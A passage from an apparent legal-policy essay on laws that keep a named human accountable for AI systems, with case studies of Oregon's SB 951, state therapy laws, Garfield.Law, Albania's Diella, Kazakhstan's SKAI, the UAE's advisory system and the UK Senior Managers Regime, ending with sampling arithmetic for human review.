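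American medicine had figureheads long before AI. Many states forbid ordinary companies to practise medicine, so that investors can't overrule doctors' judgment about patients. These states generally require doctors to own all or most of a medical practice. In Oregon, doctors must hold a majority of the shares and of the seats on the board.

Investors use two companies to control medical practices they aren't allowed to own. A doctor friendly to the investors owns the practice, often with little involvement in running it. The investors own a management company, which supplies the practice with premises, staff, billing and software for fees that can absorb most of its profit. The doctor also signs an agreement not to sell the shares without the management company's consent, and to transfer them to another doctor whenever the company asks. The investors can therefore replace the doctor when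 they choose, as they could a nominee director who had signed an undated resignation letter.

The licence requirement makes these nominees harder to find and more expensive than the ones on Sark, but it doesn't make them more independent. An excellent physician can own a practice on these terms and still have no say in how many patients the other doctors see in an hour. Telehealth companies use the same structure, and so could a firm whose AI did most of the medical consultations.

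Oregon tried to stop this with Senate Bill 951, which became law in June 2025. A company that manages a practice, and the company's owners, directors and staff, generally may not own or control a majority of the practice's shares, or serve as its directors or officers. The company also can't control the sale of the practice's shares, except in some cases, such as when the doctor who owns them dies or loses their licence.

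The law also bars a management company from exercising "de facto control" over a practice in a way that affects clinical decisions or the quality of care. Its examples include having the final say over hiring and firing clinicians, how long they spend with each patient, how they code diagnoses for billing, and the practice's prices. The company may still provide services and advice.

Like Wyoming's rule for DAOs, this rule depends on who is in control rather than whose name is on the register, but it is more precise because it lists particular decisions. Suppose a management company supplies an AI system that sets the length of appointments and chooses the billing codes. If the practice has to accept the system's decisions, the company has the final say and is probably breaking the law. If the doctors can overrule the system but never do, the company will argue that the doctors have the final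 say. A court would then have to decide whether the doctors' unused power to overrule the system satisfies the law.

It is too early to measure the law's effect, because its restrictions on management companies have applied to new arrangements only since January 2026, and existing ones have until January 2029 to comply. The law also exempts telemedicine practices with no physical location in Oregon where patients receive care. This exemption would probably cover a service like Nolla Health's, so the law may have the least effect on the companies most likely to replace doctors with AI.

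### What therapy laws reserve for humans

Some recent laws explicitly mention AI. Several states have limited its use in therapy, and the laws in Illinois, Maine and Tennessee differ considerably in what they reserve for humans.

Illinois has the most detailed of the three laws, the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which took effect in August 2025. It bars anyone from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The professional may use AI for administrative tasks such as scheduling, and for support such as keeping notes, if they take full responsibility for it. If the AI works from a recorded or transcribed session, the client must consent in writing.

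The Act then lists what a professional may not let AI do:

- make independent therapeutic decisions
- communicate therapeutically with clients
- produce treatment plans or recommendations that the professional hasn't reviewed and approved
- detect clients' emotions or mental states

Each violation can cost up to $10,000.

The rule on communication is far stronger than the rule on treatment plans because it requires the therapist to hold the conversation. A therapist can't comply by supervising a chatbot, even if they read every message before the client sees it. With treatment plans, the AI can do the work and the therapist need only review and approve it. Some therapists may approve plans without reading them, just as some directors may approve contracts. A regulator can act against a therapist who does this, but only if somebody can show that no real review took place.

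Maine's LD 2082 became law on 13 April 2026. Nobody may provide, advertise or offer therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional provides the services, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026). Like Illinois's general rule, this reserves the whole service for humans, so a company can't sell a chatbot as a therapist.

Tennessee's 2026 law reserves only the professional's title. It bars anyone from developing or deploying an AI system that advertises or represents itself as a qualified mental health professional, or as able to act as one. A chatbot can discuss a user's grief without breaking this rule if it makes no such claim. The law protects people from deception but doesn't require a human to take part.

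The stricter laws are hard to apply to general-purpose chatbots, which many people use for emotional support although nobody sells them as therapy. Illinois exempts self-help material that doesn't purport to offer therapy, and a company can argue that its chatbot only listens. In September 2025 the Associated Press reported that Ash, an app designed for therapy, was showing users in Illinois a message saying that the law had banned it but left unregulated chatbots free to cause harm. The company had an obvious interest in making that argument, but the argument is reasonable. If people who lose a specialised app turn to a general chatbot, the law has moved them to a product that its makers may have tested less carefully for emotional support.

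These laws also have a drawback that rules about directors don't. A company can nearly always find a human director, but a person in distress often can't find or afford a therapist. Reserving therapy for humans may well harm people whose only alternative to a machine is no help at all, though it helps those who would otherwise get bad advice from a machine and can see a therapist instead.

### Garfield.Law and the solicitors who answer for it

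England reserves relatively little legal work for lawyers. Anyone may give general legal advice there, so a company may offer software that gives it. The Legal Services Act 2007 reserves six activities for authorised people and firms. One is conducting litigation, which includes starting a court case and taking the formal steps that follow. A person who does this without being entitled to can go to prison for up to two years.

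In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors and their firms in England and Wales, authorised Garfield.Law. The regulator described it as the first law firm to provide its services through AI. Garfield helps businesses recover debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. At launch, it charged £2 for a polite reminder and £7.50 for a formal letter threatening a claim.

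The regulator authorised Garfield as a firm with humans in it, not as an AI system. Named solicitors are accountable for everything the software produces, and the firm must have the same kind of insurance as any other. The AI needs the client's approval before each step. It is not allowed to suggest case law, because language models sometimes invent cases. If Garfield files a hopeless claim, the regulator can discipline the solicitors, and the client can complain or sue as they could with any other firm.

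The English regulator can still discipline the solicitors who answer for Garfield, so they have as much reason to check its work as they would a junior employee's. In this important respect, the arrangement is better than the one for Doctronic, where Utah removed the threat of discipline from the doctor whose name goes on the prescription.

They may not have much time for it, though. Philip Young, the solicitor who co-founded the firm, said around the launch that he was checking every output but planned to move to sampling as the business grew. If a solicitor's time costs £60 an hour, a £2 letter pays for two minutes of it, as much time as Nolla Health's monthly fee buys from a doctor. That may be enough for a short letter about an unpaid invoice, but a contested claim probably needs more.

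### Mazur and who may conduct a case

Four months after Garfield was authorised, an English court made it much less clear how much of a case a solicitor could delegate to anyone. The law firm Charles Russell Speechlys was pursuing two former clients, Julia Mazur and Jerome Stuart, for unpaid fees, and had hired another firm, Goldsmith Bowers, to handle the claim. Mazur and Stuart objected because the Goldsmith Bowers employee handling it wasn't authorised to conduct litigation.

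In *Mazur v Charles Russell Speechlys*, decided in September 2025, Mr Justice Sheldon held that working for an authorised firm doesn't entitle someone to conduct litigation. An unauthorised employee could support a solicitor conducting a case, but couldn't conduct it themselves, even under supervision. The decision alarmed the profession because many firms, especially those handling many small claims, had long let experienced but unauthorised staff run cases while a solicitor supervised.

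CILEX, the professional body for legal executives, won its case at the Court of Appeal in March 2026. The court distinguished doing the tasks that make up litigation from being responsible for them. An unauthorised person may do the tasks on behalf of an authorised person, who is then legally the one conducting the litigation. The authorised person must remain responsible and must properly direct and supervise the work, as closely as the circumstances require.

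The High Court required an authorised human to conduct the case personally, as the Illinois therapy law requires a therapist to hold the conversation. The Court of Appeal allowed the human to delegate tasks to others, as the Illinois law allows a therapist to leave the first draft of a treatment plan to AI. The second reading is much more practical and keeps prices down for clients with small claims. It also means that only the quality of supervision separates a solicitor in charge of a case from a figurehead.

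*Mazur* was about human staff, and its reasoning is awkward to apply to AI. If a solicitor may leave the tasks to a supervised paralegal, it would be odd to bar them from leaving some to supervised software. But a paralegal can be questioned about their work, lose their job or go to prison for conducting litigation without authority, which gives them reasons to tell the solicitor when something is beyond them. A firm that uses AI has to build that behaviour into the system, as the Utah pilots do with their rules for passing cases to a doctor.

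The criminal law would also help less if the supervision failed. The 2007 Act makes it an offence for a firm to carry on a reserved activity through an employee or manager who isn't entitled to do it, but an AI system is neither an employee nor a manager. If Garfield's solicitors stopped checking its claims altogether, a prosecutor would struggle to use that offence against the firm, and clients would have to rely mainly on the regulator's power to discipline the individual solicitors.

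## Public offices and state boards: Albania, Kazakhstan and Cheyenne

Ministers, mayors and judges hold powers that no company director or solicitor has, and the law usually reserves those powers for people. But in 2025, the governments of Albania, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates announced official seats for AI systems. A year earlier, a man in Wyoming ran for mayor promising to do whatever a chatbot decided. So far, these systems seem to have been given titles and publicity but very little legal power.

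### Albania's virtual minister

Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the Albanian government's website for public services. On 11 September the prime minister, Edi Rama, presented it as a member of his new cabinet. Dawn (2025) reported that he promised Diella would decide all public tenders, in which firms compete for government contracts, and make them "100-percent corruption-free".

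An AI system can't be a minister under Albania's constitution. Article 103 opens the post to anyone eligible for parliament, which the law firm Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025) summarizes as any mentally competent citizen over 18. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) also reads Article 100 as requiring every member of the Council of Ministers to be a natural person.

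President Bajram Begaj's decrees avoided the problem by not appointing Diella to any office. The decree of 12 September that made Rama prime minister also gave him responsibility for the "establishment and functioning of the virtual minister". Three days later, Begaj appointed a cabinet of 16 that did not include Diella. Rama is therefore the responsible human, and Diella's title, like Luna's title of store manager, is not a legal office.

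Rama nevertheless had Diella address parliament by video when he presented his programme on 18 September. The avatar said, "I may not be human, but I am constitutional." Opposition members banged on their desks and shouted, and the speaker suspended the session after 25 minutes.

Anila Bisha, the actor whose face and voice the avatar uses, is suing the government for €1 million. According to *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026), Bisha had agreed to appear as a chatbot on e-Albania for one year and says nobody mentioned a ministry. The government denies misusing her likeness.

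### The Constitutional Court's answer

Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike out the parts of the decrees that concerned Diella. They argued that the president had invented a new kind of ministry and given Rama a responsibility with no basis in the constitution or in law. The court rejected the request by a majority on 8 October 2026. Its announcement, which appears in Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026), considers three powers the court might have used:

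1. The court can review general rules, but these provisions affected only Rama and created no new powers or institutions.
2. It can settle disputes between state bodies over their powers, but the 39 members were not a party to any such dispute or directly harmed by one.
3. It can review whether the holder of a constitutional office was eligible for it, but here there was no office-holder.

The court published its full reasons a month later. According to Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), the court held that Diella is a computer program without legal capacity, so the rules on who may be a minister don't apply to it. The court also found that Diella isn't a ministry, because it has no staff structure, property or legal responsibility of its own. Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented and would have struck down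 the provisions as unconstitutional.

The majority's reasoning shows a gap in natural-person requirements. These requirements exclude unsuitable candidates, but a program is not a candidate, so the rule for ministers could not stop Rama from calling a program a minister. Britain's unused ban on corporate directors has a similar gap.

The court did write that using a technological tool cannot create, expand, transfer or replace public powers, and this limit could matter more than the title. If an official rejected a bid only because Diella had scored it badly, the losing firm could cite the limit to argue that nobody with the power to decide had made the decision. But the official could reply that they had read the score and agreed with it. The announcement doesn't explain how much thought an official must give to a decision before it counts as theirs.

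### What Diella does, and the agency behind it

Rama's government now describes a much more limited system than the one he promised. His office told the investigative outlet Slow Media Albania in a written statement that Diella makes no administrative or legal decisions by itself, and that formal responsibility stays with the person or institution that uses it to make a final decision (quoted in Transitions, *Albania's AI Turn*, 2026).

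It isn't clear that Diella has done any work on tenders. The Constitutional Court described it as a tool for processing data in procurement. But Besmir Semanaj, an IT expert, told Shehu in February that there was no public evidence it had become an autonomous decision-maker. In August, IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reported that the government had still not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders. Its documented achievements are clerical. Before its promotion, Rama's office credited it with 972,000 interactions with the public and 36,000 documents.

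If officials start to rely on Diella, they may struggle to check its advice. The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI), which built the system and runs e-Albania, restricts technical information, citing national security. A procurement officer could then take the blame for a recommendation they could not test, much like the people in Elish's "moral crumple zones".

AKSHI is under investigation for corruption. Prosecutors accuse senior officials there of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. In December 2025 a special court ordered measures against several of them, including house arrest. IntelliNews, citing the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, reports that prosecutors have charged the agency's director, its deputy director and two owners of technology companies. Authorities have also ordered the seizure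 of more than €40 million in property, vehicles and money. None of the accused had been indicted by August. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reported in September that the investigation was continuing. Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders.

The allegations remain unproven, but they point to a weakness in Rama's plan. The people who set the software's scoring rules, choose its data or edit its records can still be bribed, even though the software can't. A corrupt member of a tender committee can usually spoil one tender at a time, whereas a corrupt administrator could tilt every tender the system scores. The government says Diella's decisions will be auditable, which would help a great deal if the auditors were independent of AKSHI and could see how the system worked.

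### A vote on the board of Samruk-Kazyna

Samruk-Kazyna is Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, through which the state owns much of the country's oil, gas, power, railway and mining industry. On 2 October 2025, the fund announced in *First in the Region* that its board had a "digital independent member" with voting rights, a system called SKAI. SKAI analyses regulations, internal documents and the board's decisions since 2008. At the first meeting SKAI took part in, the board reviewed the fund's results for the first nine months of the year, according to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors*.

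This announcement went further than Albania's, because a vote on a board is a legal power. It is also hard to reconcile with Article 54 of Kazakhstan's 2003 law on joint-stock companies, which allows only natural persons to serve on a board. Unless a newer law or the separate statute that also governs Samruk-Kazyna makes an exception, SKAI is not a director and its vote doesn't count.

Official descriptions of SKAI don't settle the matter. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* page lists it as a board member but, unlike several of the humans, not as an independent director. KASE's *Changes in composition of the Board of Directors* (2025), a stock exchange notice from December, gives the board's size as "eight people" without indicating whether SKAI is one of them. Samruk-Kazyna's annual report for 2025 uses the name for a set of AI assistants in areas such as human resources and industrial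 safety.

SKAI's legal status would matter most if the board were divided. If eight human directors split four to four and the chair had no casting vote, SKAI would decide the outcome, and anyone who objected would have a strong argument that the resolution was void. But it is hard to see who would sue Samruk-Kazyna, because the fund's only shareholder, the Kazakh state, elects the directors.

No record of SKAI's votes appears to be public, so nobody outside the fund can tell whether it has ever changed a decision. The news agency Fergana asked at the outset whether the appointment was a publicity stunt. The evidence so far fits a publicity stunt better than a transfer of power, although the board may well find SKAI's analysis useful.

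SKAI comes closest in practice to Li's proposal for a minority of AI directors, but it seems to lack most of Li's safeguards. Its independence as a director is also doubtful. It learns what to recommend from the board's past decisions, so it will probably favour what the board has usually done, and the people who maintain it presumably work for the fund.

### An adviser on every federal board

The United Arab Emirates gave its AI system a wider role but no vote. In the Government of Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces changes in the UAE government*, Prime Minister Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid said the National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026. It would also join the Ministerial Development Council and the boards of all federal bodies and government companies, and analyse their decisions in real time. Middle East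 AI News' *UAE puts AI transformation at the heart of government* reports that the system is now in use on the federal boards.

An adviser needs no legal capacity, so this arrangement avoids the difficulties in Albania and Kazakhstan. Its official title is also the most honest of the three, because the human members keep all the formal control and can't claim that the system outvoted them.

The Emirati system could still turn out to be the most influential, because it advises every federal board. SKAI has at most one vote on one board, and the other members can ignore it. If the Emirati system consistently underestimates a particular risk, all the federal boards may make the same mistake at once. In an ordinary government, one board's advisers might catch what another's missed. The experiments on automation bias suggest that at least some members will accept the system's advice too readily.

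The government has published little about how often ministers follow the system's advice or what happens when they disagree with it. A record of the advice and the final decision would help. If a board departed from the advice in one case out of ten and could explain why, its members would probably be exercising judgment. Never departing from it could mean that they weren't exercising judgment, or that the advice was very good.

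The advisory seat may also matter less than the government's wider plans. Middle East AI News reports that the government aims to use AI agents across half of its sectors and operations within two years. Even without a title or a seat, an agent that approves permits or payments would effectively control those decisions unless somebody checked them.

### Cheyenne's "meat avatar"

Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, in 2024 and promised to govern by following a chatbot he had built with ChatGPT. He called it VIC, for Virtual Integrated Citizen, and described himself as its "meat avatar". According to StateScoop, he would have attended ribbon-cuttings and signed the papers that made VIC's policies official.

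The city's form asked candidates to write their names exactly as they wanted them to appear on the ballot, and Miller wrote "Vic". Wyoming's Secretary of State, Chuck Gray, objected that the name was fictitious. The city clerk replied that municipal clerks had no authority to interfere with a candidate's choice of name (Cowboy State Daily, *Cheyenne City Clerk Says Artificial Intelligence Candidate For Mayor Is OK*, 2024). The clerk passed the application on.

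In July, Debra Lee, the county clerk, decided that the ballot would list Victor Miller. Lee (2024) wrote that only qualified electors can be candidates under Wyoming law, and that Miller was a registered voter who had applied in person. The law may allow candidates to use the name by which people generally know them, but people did not generally know Miller as VIC. She also wrote that there was "no Artificial Intelligence (AI) candidate" in the county.

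This was enough because the law restricts who can run for office, not how they make decisions once elected. A mayor may follow the advice of a party or a spouse. Miller's promise wasn't legally binding either, so he could have overruled VIC from his first day in office. As mayor, he would have had to answer for anything he signed. Wyoming is stricter about its DAOs, which dissolve if no natural person controls them, but a court would struggle to apply that test to an elected politician who chooses to follow an AI.

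Miller was open about his plan, so Cheyenne's voters knew about it and could reject it. He came fourth in the August primary, with 327 of 11,036 votes, about 3%. The incumbent, Patrick Collins, received 6,286. A candidate who intended to follow a chatbot but didn't mention it would have met the same legal requirements and might have done better.

If Miller had won, OpenAI would also have had some influence over the city, because it could have changed or withdrawn the model behind VIC. Voters would have had no say in that decision, although they could have removed the mayor at the next election.

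Miller tried again in 2026, this time for the United States Senate. KOWB, a local radio station, reports that after consulting the state attorney general's office, Gray asked Miller to resubmit his application and specify that he was running as a "qualified elector" and not as an AI bot. Miller instead asked a federal court to block the requirement.

The four questions give quite similar answers for all four systems, since a human keeps the legal power to decide in each case.

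| | Diella | SKAI | UAE system | VIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the human? | Rama, and the official who signs each decision | The human directors | Ministers and board members | Miller |
| What can they know? | Possibly little, if AKSHI withholds technical details from other officials | The board papers as well as SKAI's analysis | Their own papers and staff advice as well as the system's | Everything a mayor normally sees |
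| Can they stop the system? | Yes, and tenders could go on without it | Yes, by outvoting it, or the state could remove it | Yes, by ignoring its advice | Yes, by breaking a promise |
| What do they lose if they fail? | Rama could lose office, and officials their jobs | Their seats, if the state objects | Their posts | The next election |
| What power has the AI gained? | None that anyone has shown | At most one vote, probably not a valid one | No formal power, but possibly much influence | None, because Miller lost |

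### Who may be an arbitrator in France

France has an unusually direct rule that arbitrators must be human. An arbitrator is a private judge whom the parties to a dispute agree to obey, and whose decision, called an award, courts will normally enforce. Under Légifrance's *Article 1450* (2011), part of the Code of Civil Procedure, only a natural person with full legal rights may serve as an arbitrator. If the parties name a company, it may only organise the arbitration.

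The wording deals with AI better than most rules about directors do, because it covers who carries out the task as well as who holds the title. An arbitrator who asked AI to decide a case and then signed the result would arguably break the rule. *AI and Arbitration* (2025), a commentary by the law firm Clyde & Co, takes the article to mean that AI must stay in a "completely supportive role".

The article covers less than that summary suggests. It is in the part of the code on domestic arbitration, as Lee, Dessault and colleagues (2025) also point out in *International Arbitration 2025*, and the rules for international cases don't incorporate it. Many of the largest disputes that arbitrators hear in Paris are international.

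A French law of 2019 deals with AI more explicitly but is easier to satisfy. Online arbitration services can apply for official certification, and *Arbitration open data justice and artificial intelligence* (Kluwer Arbitration Blog, 2020) explains that a service can't qualify if it relies exclusively on AI to reach decisions. If it uses AI as an aid, it must tell the parties and get their consent. A service that paid somebody to approve each award in thirty seconds could argue that it did not rely exclusively on AI. Article 1450 would be harder to satisfy this way, because that person would hardly be carrying out an arbitrator's task.

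Arbitrators have good reasons to do the work themselves. The parties often choose them by name, they can read the whole file, and they can decline to use AI. They would lose future appointments if they became known for careless awards. But they are under pressure to save time, and the parties can't observe their deliberations.

An American case shows how hard it can be to prove that an arbitrator relied on AI. In April 2025 John LaPaglia, a consumer who had lost an arbitration against the games company Valve, asked a federal court in California to set the award aside. He alleged that the arbitrator had exceeded his powers by handing part of the judging to AI. As evidence, he claimed that the award relied on facts that were untrue or never presented to the arbitrator, and that the arbitrator had mentioned using ChatGPT to write a short article. But human arbitrators make factual mistakes too,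 and using ChatGPT for an article doesn't prove using it for an award. A party in France could face the same difficulty under Article 1450, because French law keeps arbitrators' deliberations secret.

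## Attaching duties to a named human: UK senior managers and designs for a stronger rule

The UK's Senior Managers Regime requires a bank to record in advance which executive is responsible for each part of its business, which makes it easier for regulators to identify who is answerable when something goes wrong. The regime comes closer than ordinary company law to making a named human supervise work done by somebody or something else.

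The regime began in 2016, in response to the financial crisis. Two regulators enforce it. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, is responsible for the soundness of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) for how firms treat their customers. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) describes how it works. The main requirements are:

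- **Approval.** A firm must get a regulator's approval before it appoints someone to a senior management function, such as chief executive. The regulator considers whether the person is fit and proper for the job.
- **A statement of responsibilities.** The firm must set out in writing what each senior manager is responsible for, and keep the document up to date.
- **Reasonable steps.** If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can fine or ban the manager for not having taken reasonable steps to prevent it.

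The regulator has to prove that the steps were inadequate. Parliament had planned to make managers prove that they had acted properly, but dropped the idea before it took effect. Even so, the regulator can bring a case itself, whereas British directors' duties are normally for the company to enforce.

### The TSB migration

In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, with disastrous results. TSB had been using the systems of its former owner, Lloyds. Its new owner, the Spanish bank Sabadell, wanted it to use a version of Sabadell's platform, and TSB hired Sabadell's IT subsidiaries, known as SABIS, to build and run it. SABIS relied on other suppliers for parts of the work.

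The main move took place over the weekend of 20 to 22 April. The data arrived safely, but online, telephone and mobile banking failed, and the problems affected all 550 branches. Some customers waited more than six months for normal service, and TSB paid £32.7 million in redress, according to Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB's ex-information head for IT failings*. The two regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in December 2022, according to a Bank of England news release.

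Four months later the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, who had been TSB's chief information officer. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) quotes his statement of responsibilities, which made him responsible for designing and managing the migration. He was also responsible for TSB's relationship with SABIS, and the bank's risk register listed him as owner of the risk that the migration would disrupt the bank's services.

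About two weeks before the move, SABIS said in a letter that it was confident the platform was ready. Some tests were unfinished, and SABIS was relying on confirmations from its own suppliers that came with caveats. The PRA described these assurances as partly "statements of good intention or expectation". Abarca told his colleagues in a single paragraph that he was satisfied they could rely on the letter. He did not attach it, and it was not in the board's papers. He had not checked whether SABIS had examined its suppliers' claims critically, nor had he made sure that TSB formally reassessed SABIS after several smaller transfers ran into trouble.

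The PRA set Abarca's fine at £116,600 and cut it by 30%, to £81,620, because he settled. It accepted that he had believed throughout that TSB would not migrate until it was ready. A sincere belief had protected the Weavering directors in the Cayman Islands from liability, but the PRA still fined Abarca because it asked whether his steps were reasonable.

This is the closest precedent for making someone answer for an AI system that they neither built nor run. The PRA fined Abarca for relying too heavily on a supplier's assurances. It did not accuse him of causing the technical faults, which lay mostly in configuration, capacity and coding. The PRA could make almost the same argument against an executive responsible for a bank's lending who relied in this way on an AI developer's test results, or on an AI system's own report that everything was working well.

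The precedent has limits. Abarca settled, so no tribunal tested the PRA's reasoning. He also faced one major scheduled decision, with months of warning signs and the option of delay, which he had already helped TSB to take once. A manager responsible for an AI system may face thousands of small decisions a day, with no obvious point at which to ask for proof. Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime* notes that the PRA's findings concerned assurances Abarca himself gave, so the case leaves open whether a senior manager is liable for misconduct by the people under them. It also leaves open whether a manager is liable for misconduct by software.

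### A rarely used power and a lighter regime

Regulators investigate senior managers far more often than they punish them publicly. Macfarlanes cited FCA figures showing 47 open investigations into senior managers in April 2022, and expected more fines within two years. Few cases about poor supervision have become public. In the best-known earlier case, in 2018, the regulators fined Barclays' chief executive, Jes Staley, for his own misconduct in trying to identify a whistleblower. An investigation can frighten a manager even if it ends without a penalty, so the number of fines understates the regime's effect. But with so few decided cases, managers have little guidance on what "reasonable steps" means.

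The government and the regulators also want to halve the regime's administrative burden. Under the Treasury's plans, firms could appoint some senior managers after doing their own checks and simply notify the regulator. Parliament would repeal the detailed statutory rules on statements of responsibilities, and the regulators would write their own. HFW's *Key update on SM&CR reforms* reports that a bill containing these changes entered the House of Lords in May 2026 and had reached committee stage by the end of June.

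Since April 2026, someone has been able to fill a senior post temporarily while the regulator considers the application, as long as the firm applies within 12 weeks. Firms also now have up to six months to report changes to a statement of responsibilities. If a firm hands its lending decisions to an AI system in January and changes who is responsible for them, the regulator might not see the new name until July.

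Most of this is sensible for ordinary appointments, and managers whom firms appoint just by notifying the regulator would have the same duties as the rest. The FCA says the PRA already decides 98% of applications within two months, so delay is a weaker argument for the change. Approval is also the only point when an outsider could ask candidates whether they understand the AI system they will answer for. A minority of respondents to the Treasury's consultation warned that, without approval, group headquarters might press firms into unsuitable appointments. The regulators would keep the power to require approval at particular firms, and could use it wherever an AI system does most of the work.

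### What regulators say about AI

The FCA does not plan any special rules for AI. In its July 2026 statement on AI in retail finance, the FCA said it relies on the Senior Managers Regime and on firms' general duty to look after consumers.

Parliament's Treasury Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, had criticised this in January as a "wait and see" approach, according to BusinessWorld's *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say*. The committee wanted the FCA to publish guidance by the end of the year on how much assurance senior managers need to be judged to have done enough about harm from AI. Its report quotes the FCA's David Geale as saying that individuals are "on the hook" for such harm. Aveni's *AI agents and the SMCR* (2026), a post by a firm that sells AI to financial companies, notes that the FCA had not yet explained what managers must do to meet this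 responsibility.

The FCA published the Mills Review in July. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes Mills Review into AI* (2026) reports that the review considers the regime robust where AI supports human decisions, and raises the question of how to apply it as systems become more autonomous. According to Aveni, the regime comes under strain when humans only approve or observe what the system does, because a firm then struggles to show that anyone has meaningful control. Helen, who approves whatever appears on her screen, is an example. The review recommends clearer guidance on reasonable steps. CMS's *The Mills Review* notes that firms asked for no AI-specific rule changes, but that how the obligation applies is still an open question.

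On 19 October the FCA published guidance with examples of good and poor practice, *AI in financial services* (2026). LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), which reproduces a briefing by the law firm Latham & Watkins, lists governance and accountability as one of its three subjects. Latham & Watkins expects closer scrutiny of firms. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* also expect enforcement, because the FCA has found failings at more than 200 firms. But David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, complained that the guidance does little to clarify what regulators expect, according to Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026).

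On 24 November the FCA reminded firms that a firm's obligations stay with the business and its senior managers when it uses AI agents (Professional Adviser, *FCA warning on agentic AI*, 2026). The FCA is most concerned about agents that move money, arrange borrowing or invest at speed and scale (Albu, *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, 2026).

A British bank executive in December 2026 knows who will be blamed, but not how many of an AI system's decisions somebody has to read. The FCA has a reasonable excuse for not giving a number, because systems differ and firms would treat any number as a target to meet as cheaply as possible. Even so, we can rule out some numbers with arithmetic.

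### What one person can check

If a lender's AI system makes 10,000 decisions a day, one person reviewing them all over eight hours without breaks would have about 2.9 seconds for each. Nobody can judge a loan application in that time, so if a rule required one person to review every decision, that person would sign them off without assessing them.

The reviewer could instead read a random sample. If a fraction $p$ of decisions are faulty and the reviewer reads $n$ of them, the chance of finding at least one fault is

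$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

With 300 decisions a day, the reviewer has 96 seconds for each. The results depend heavily on how common the faults are.

| Share of decisions that are faulty | Faults per day | Chance that 300 checks find at least one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 95% | About 300 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 26% | About 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 1 | 3% | About 30,000 |

These figures assume that the sample is random, that faults occur independently at a steady rate, and that reviewers recognise every fault they see. The last assumption is the most optimistic, given the experimental findings on automation bias. If reviewers recognise only half the faults they see, the 95% in the first row falls to 78% and the 3% in the last row falls to 1.5%.

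Finding one fault also doesn't correct the others. In the first row, the reviewer catches about three of the day's 100 faults, and the other 97 reach customers. Catching three is enough if the reviewer can stop the system and have someone investigate. In the last row, the reviewer needs 100 days to have a 95% chance of finding even one fault, and by then the system will have made about 100 faulty decisions. Whether that matters depends on how much harm a fault does. Utah's staged review of AI prescriptions ends in sampling of this kind, which would be far too little for a drug that could kill somebody.

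The reviewer can do much better by choosing what to read. If 50 of the 10,000 decisions involve large sums, one person can spend nearly ten minutes on each of them. A second AI system could read everything and pass on the 100 most doubtful decisions, which would leave almost five minutes for each. This would help a great deal if the two systems made different mistakes. If they came from the same developer or learned from the same data, they might well miss the same faults, and the reviewer would depend on two systems instead of one.

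The lender would need 34 people to check all 10,000 decisions at 96 seconds each. That may be worth the expense for some kinds of decision, but a competitor that employs one person will undercut the lender.

### Choosing the human

A stronger natural-person requirement would have to give the named human time, knowledge and power as well as blame. The simplest first step is to cap how many roles one person can hold. Section 165 of India's Companies Act 2013 limits a person to 20 directorships at once, no more than ten of them in public companies. EU banking law normally limits directors of significant banks to one executive and two non-executive directorships, or four non-executive ones.

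A cap on directorships mainly affects what a director can know about each company, because it gives them time to find out. Phil Crowshaw's 3,378 companies would have needed 169 directors under the Indian limit. Each director could have spent 100 hours a year per company, compared with Crowshaw's 35 minutes. The burden on genuine directors is small, except in corporate groups with dozens of subsidiaries.

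Owners could get round a cap on directorships by recruiting more nominees. Journalists linked 28 people to more than 21,500 companies. With a limit of 20 companies each, the same companies would need about 1,075 nominees, which would make the trade more expensive but wouldn't end it. A cap also ignores the size of each company. A single AI-run company can make more decisions in a day than 20 small firms make in a year, and its director would be well within the limit. Capping the number of AI decisions for which one person can be responsible would address this more directly, but firms and regulators would argue about what counts as one decision.

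Another way to address the same question is to test competence. The Senior Managers Regime already includes such a test, the check on whether a candidate is fit and proper. The EU's AI Act requires firms that use a high-risk AI system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act's high-risk rules cover hiring software but not company management as such, so they would apply to the part of Helen's system that picks warehouse staff but not to the part that signs contracts.

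The best test would measure whether the person can find faults. Airport security software does this by adding fake images of weapons to the X-rays of real bags and recording whether the operator notices them. A regulator could require firms to plant faults in an AI system's decisions in the same way. A firm would then know whether its reviewer noticed 90% of the planted faults or 30%, and could use that figure in the formula above. Ben Green has made a related proposal, that agencies should show evidence that their human oversight works.

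Such tests take time and would burden small firms. Firms could also plant easy faults or treat the exercise as paperwork. Financial firms already have to certify every year that staff in important roles below senior manager level are fit and proper, and several respondents to the Treasury's consultation said that the certificate had become a formality.

### Reserved decisions and a tested off switch

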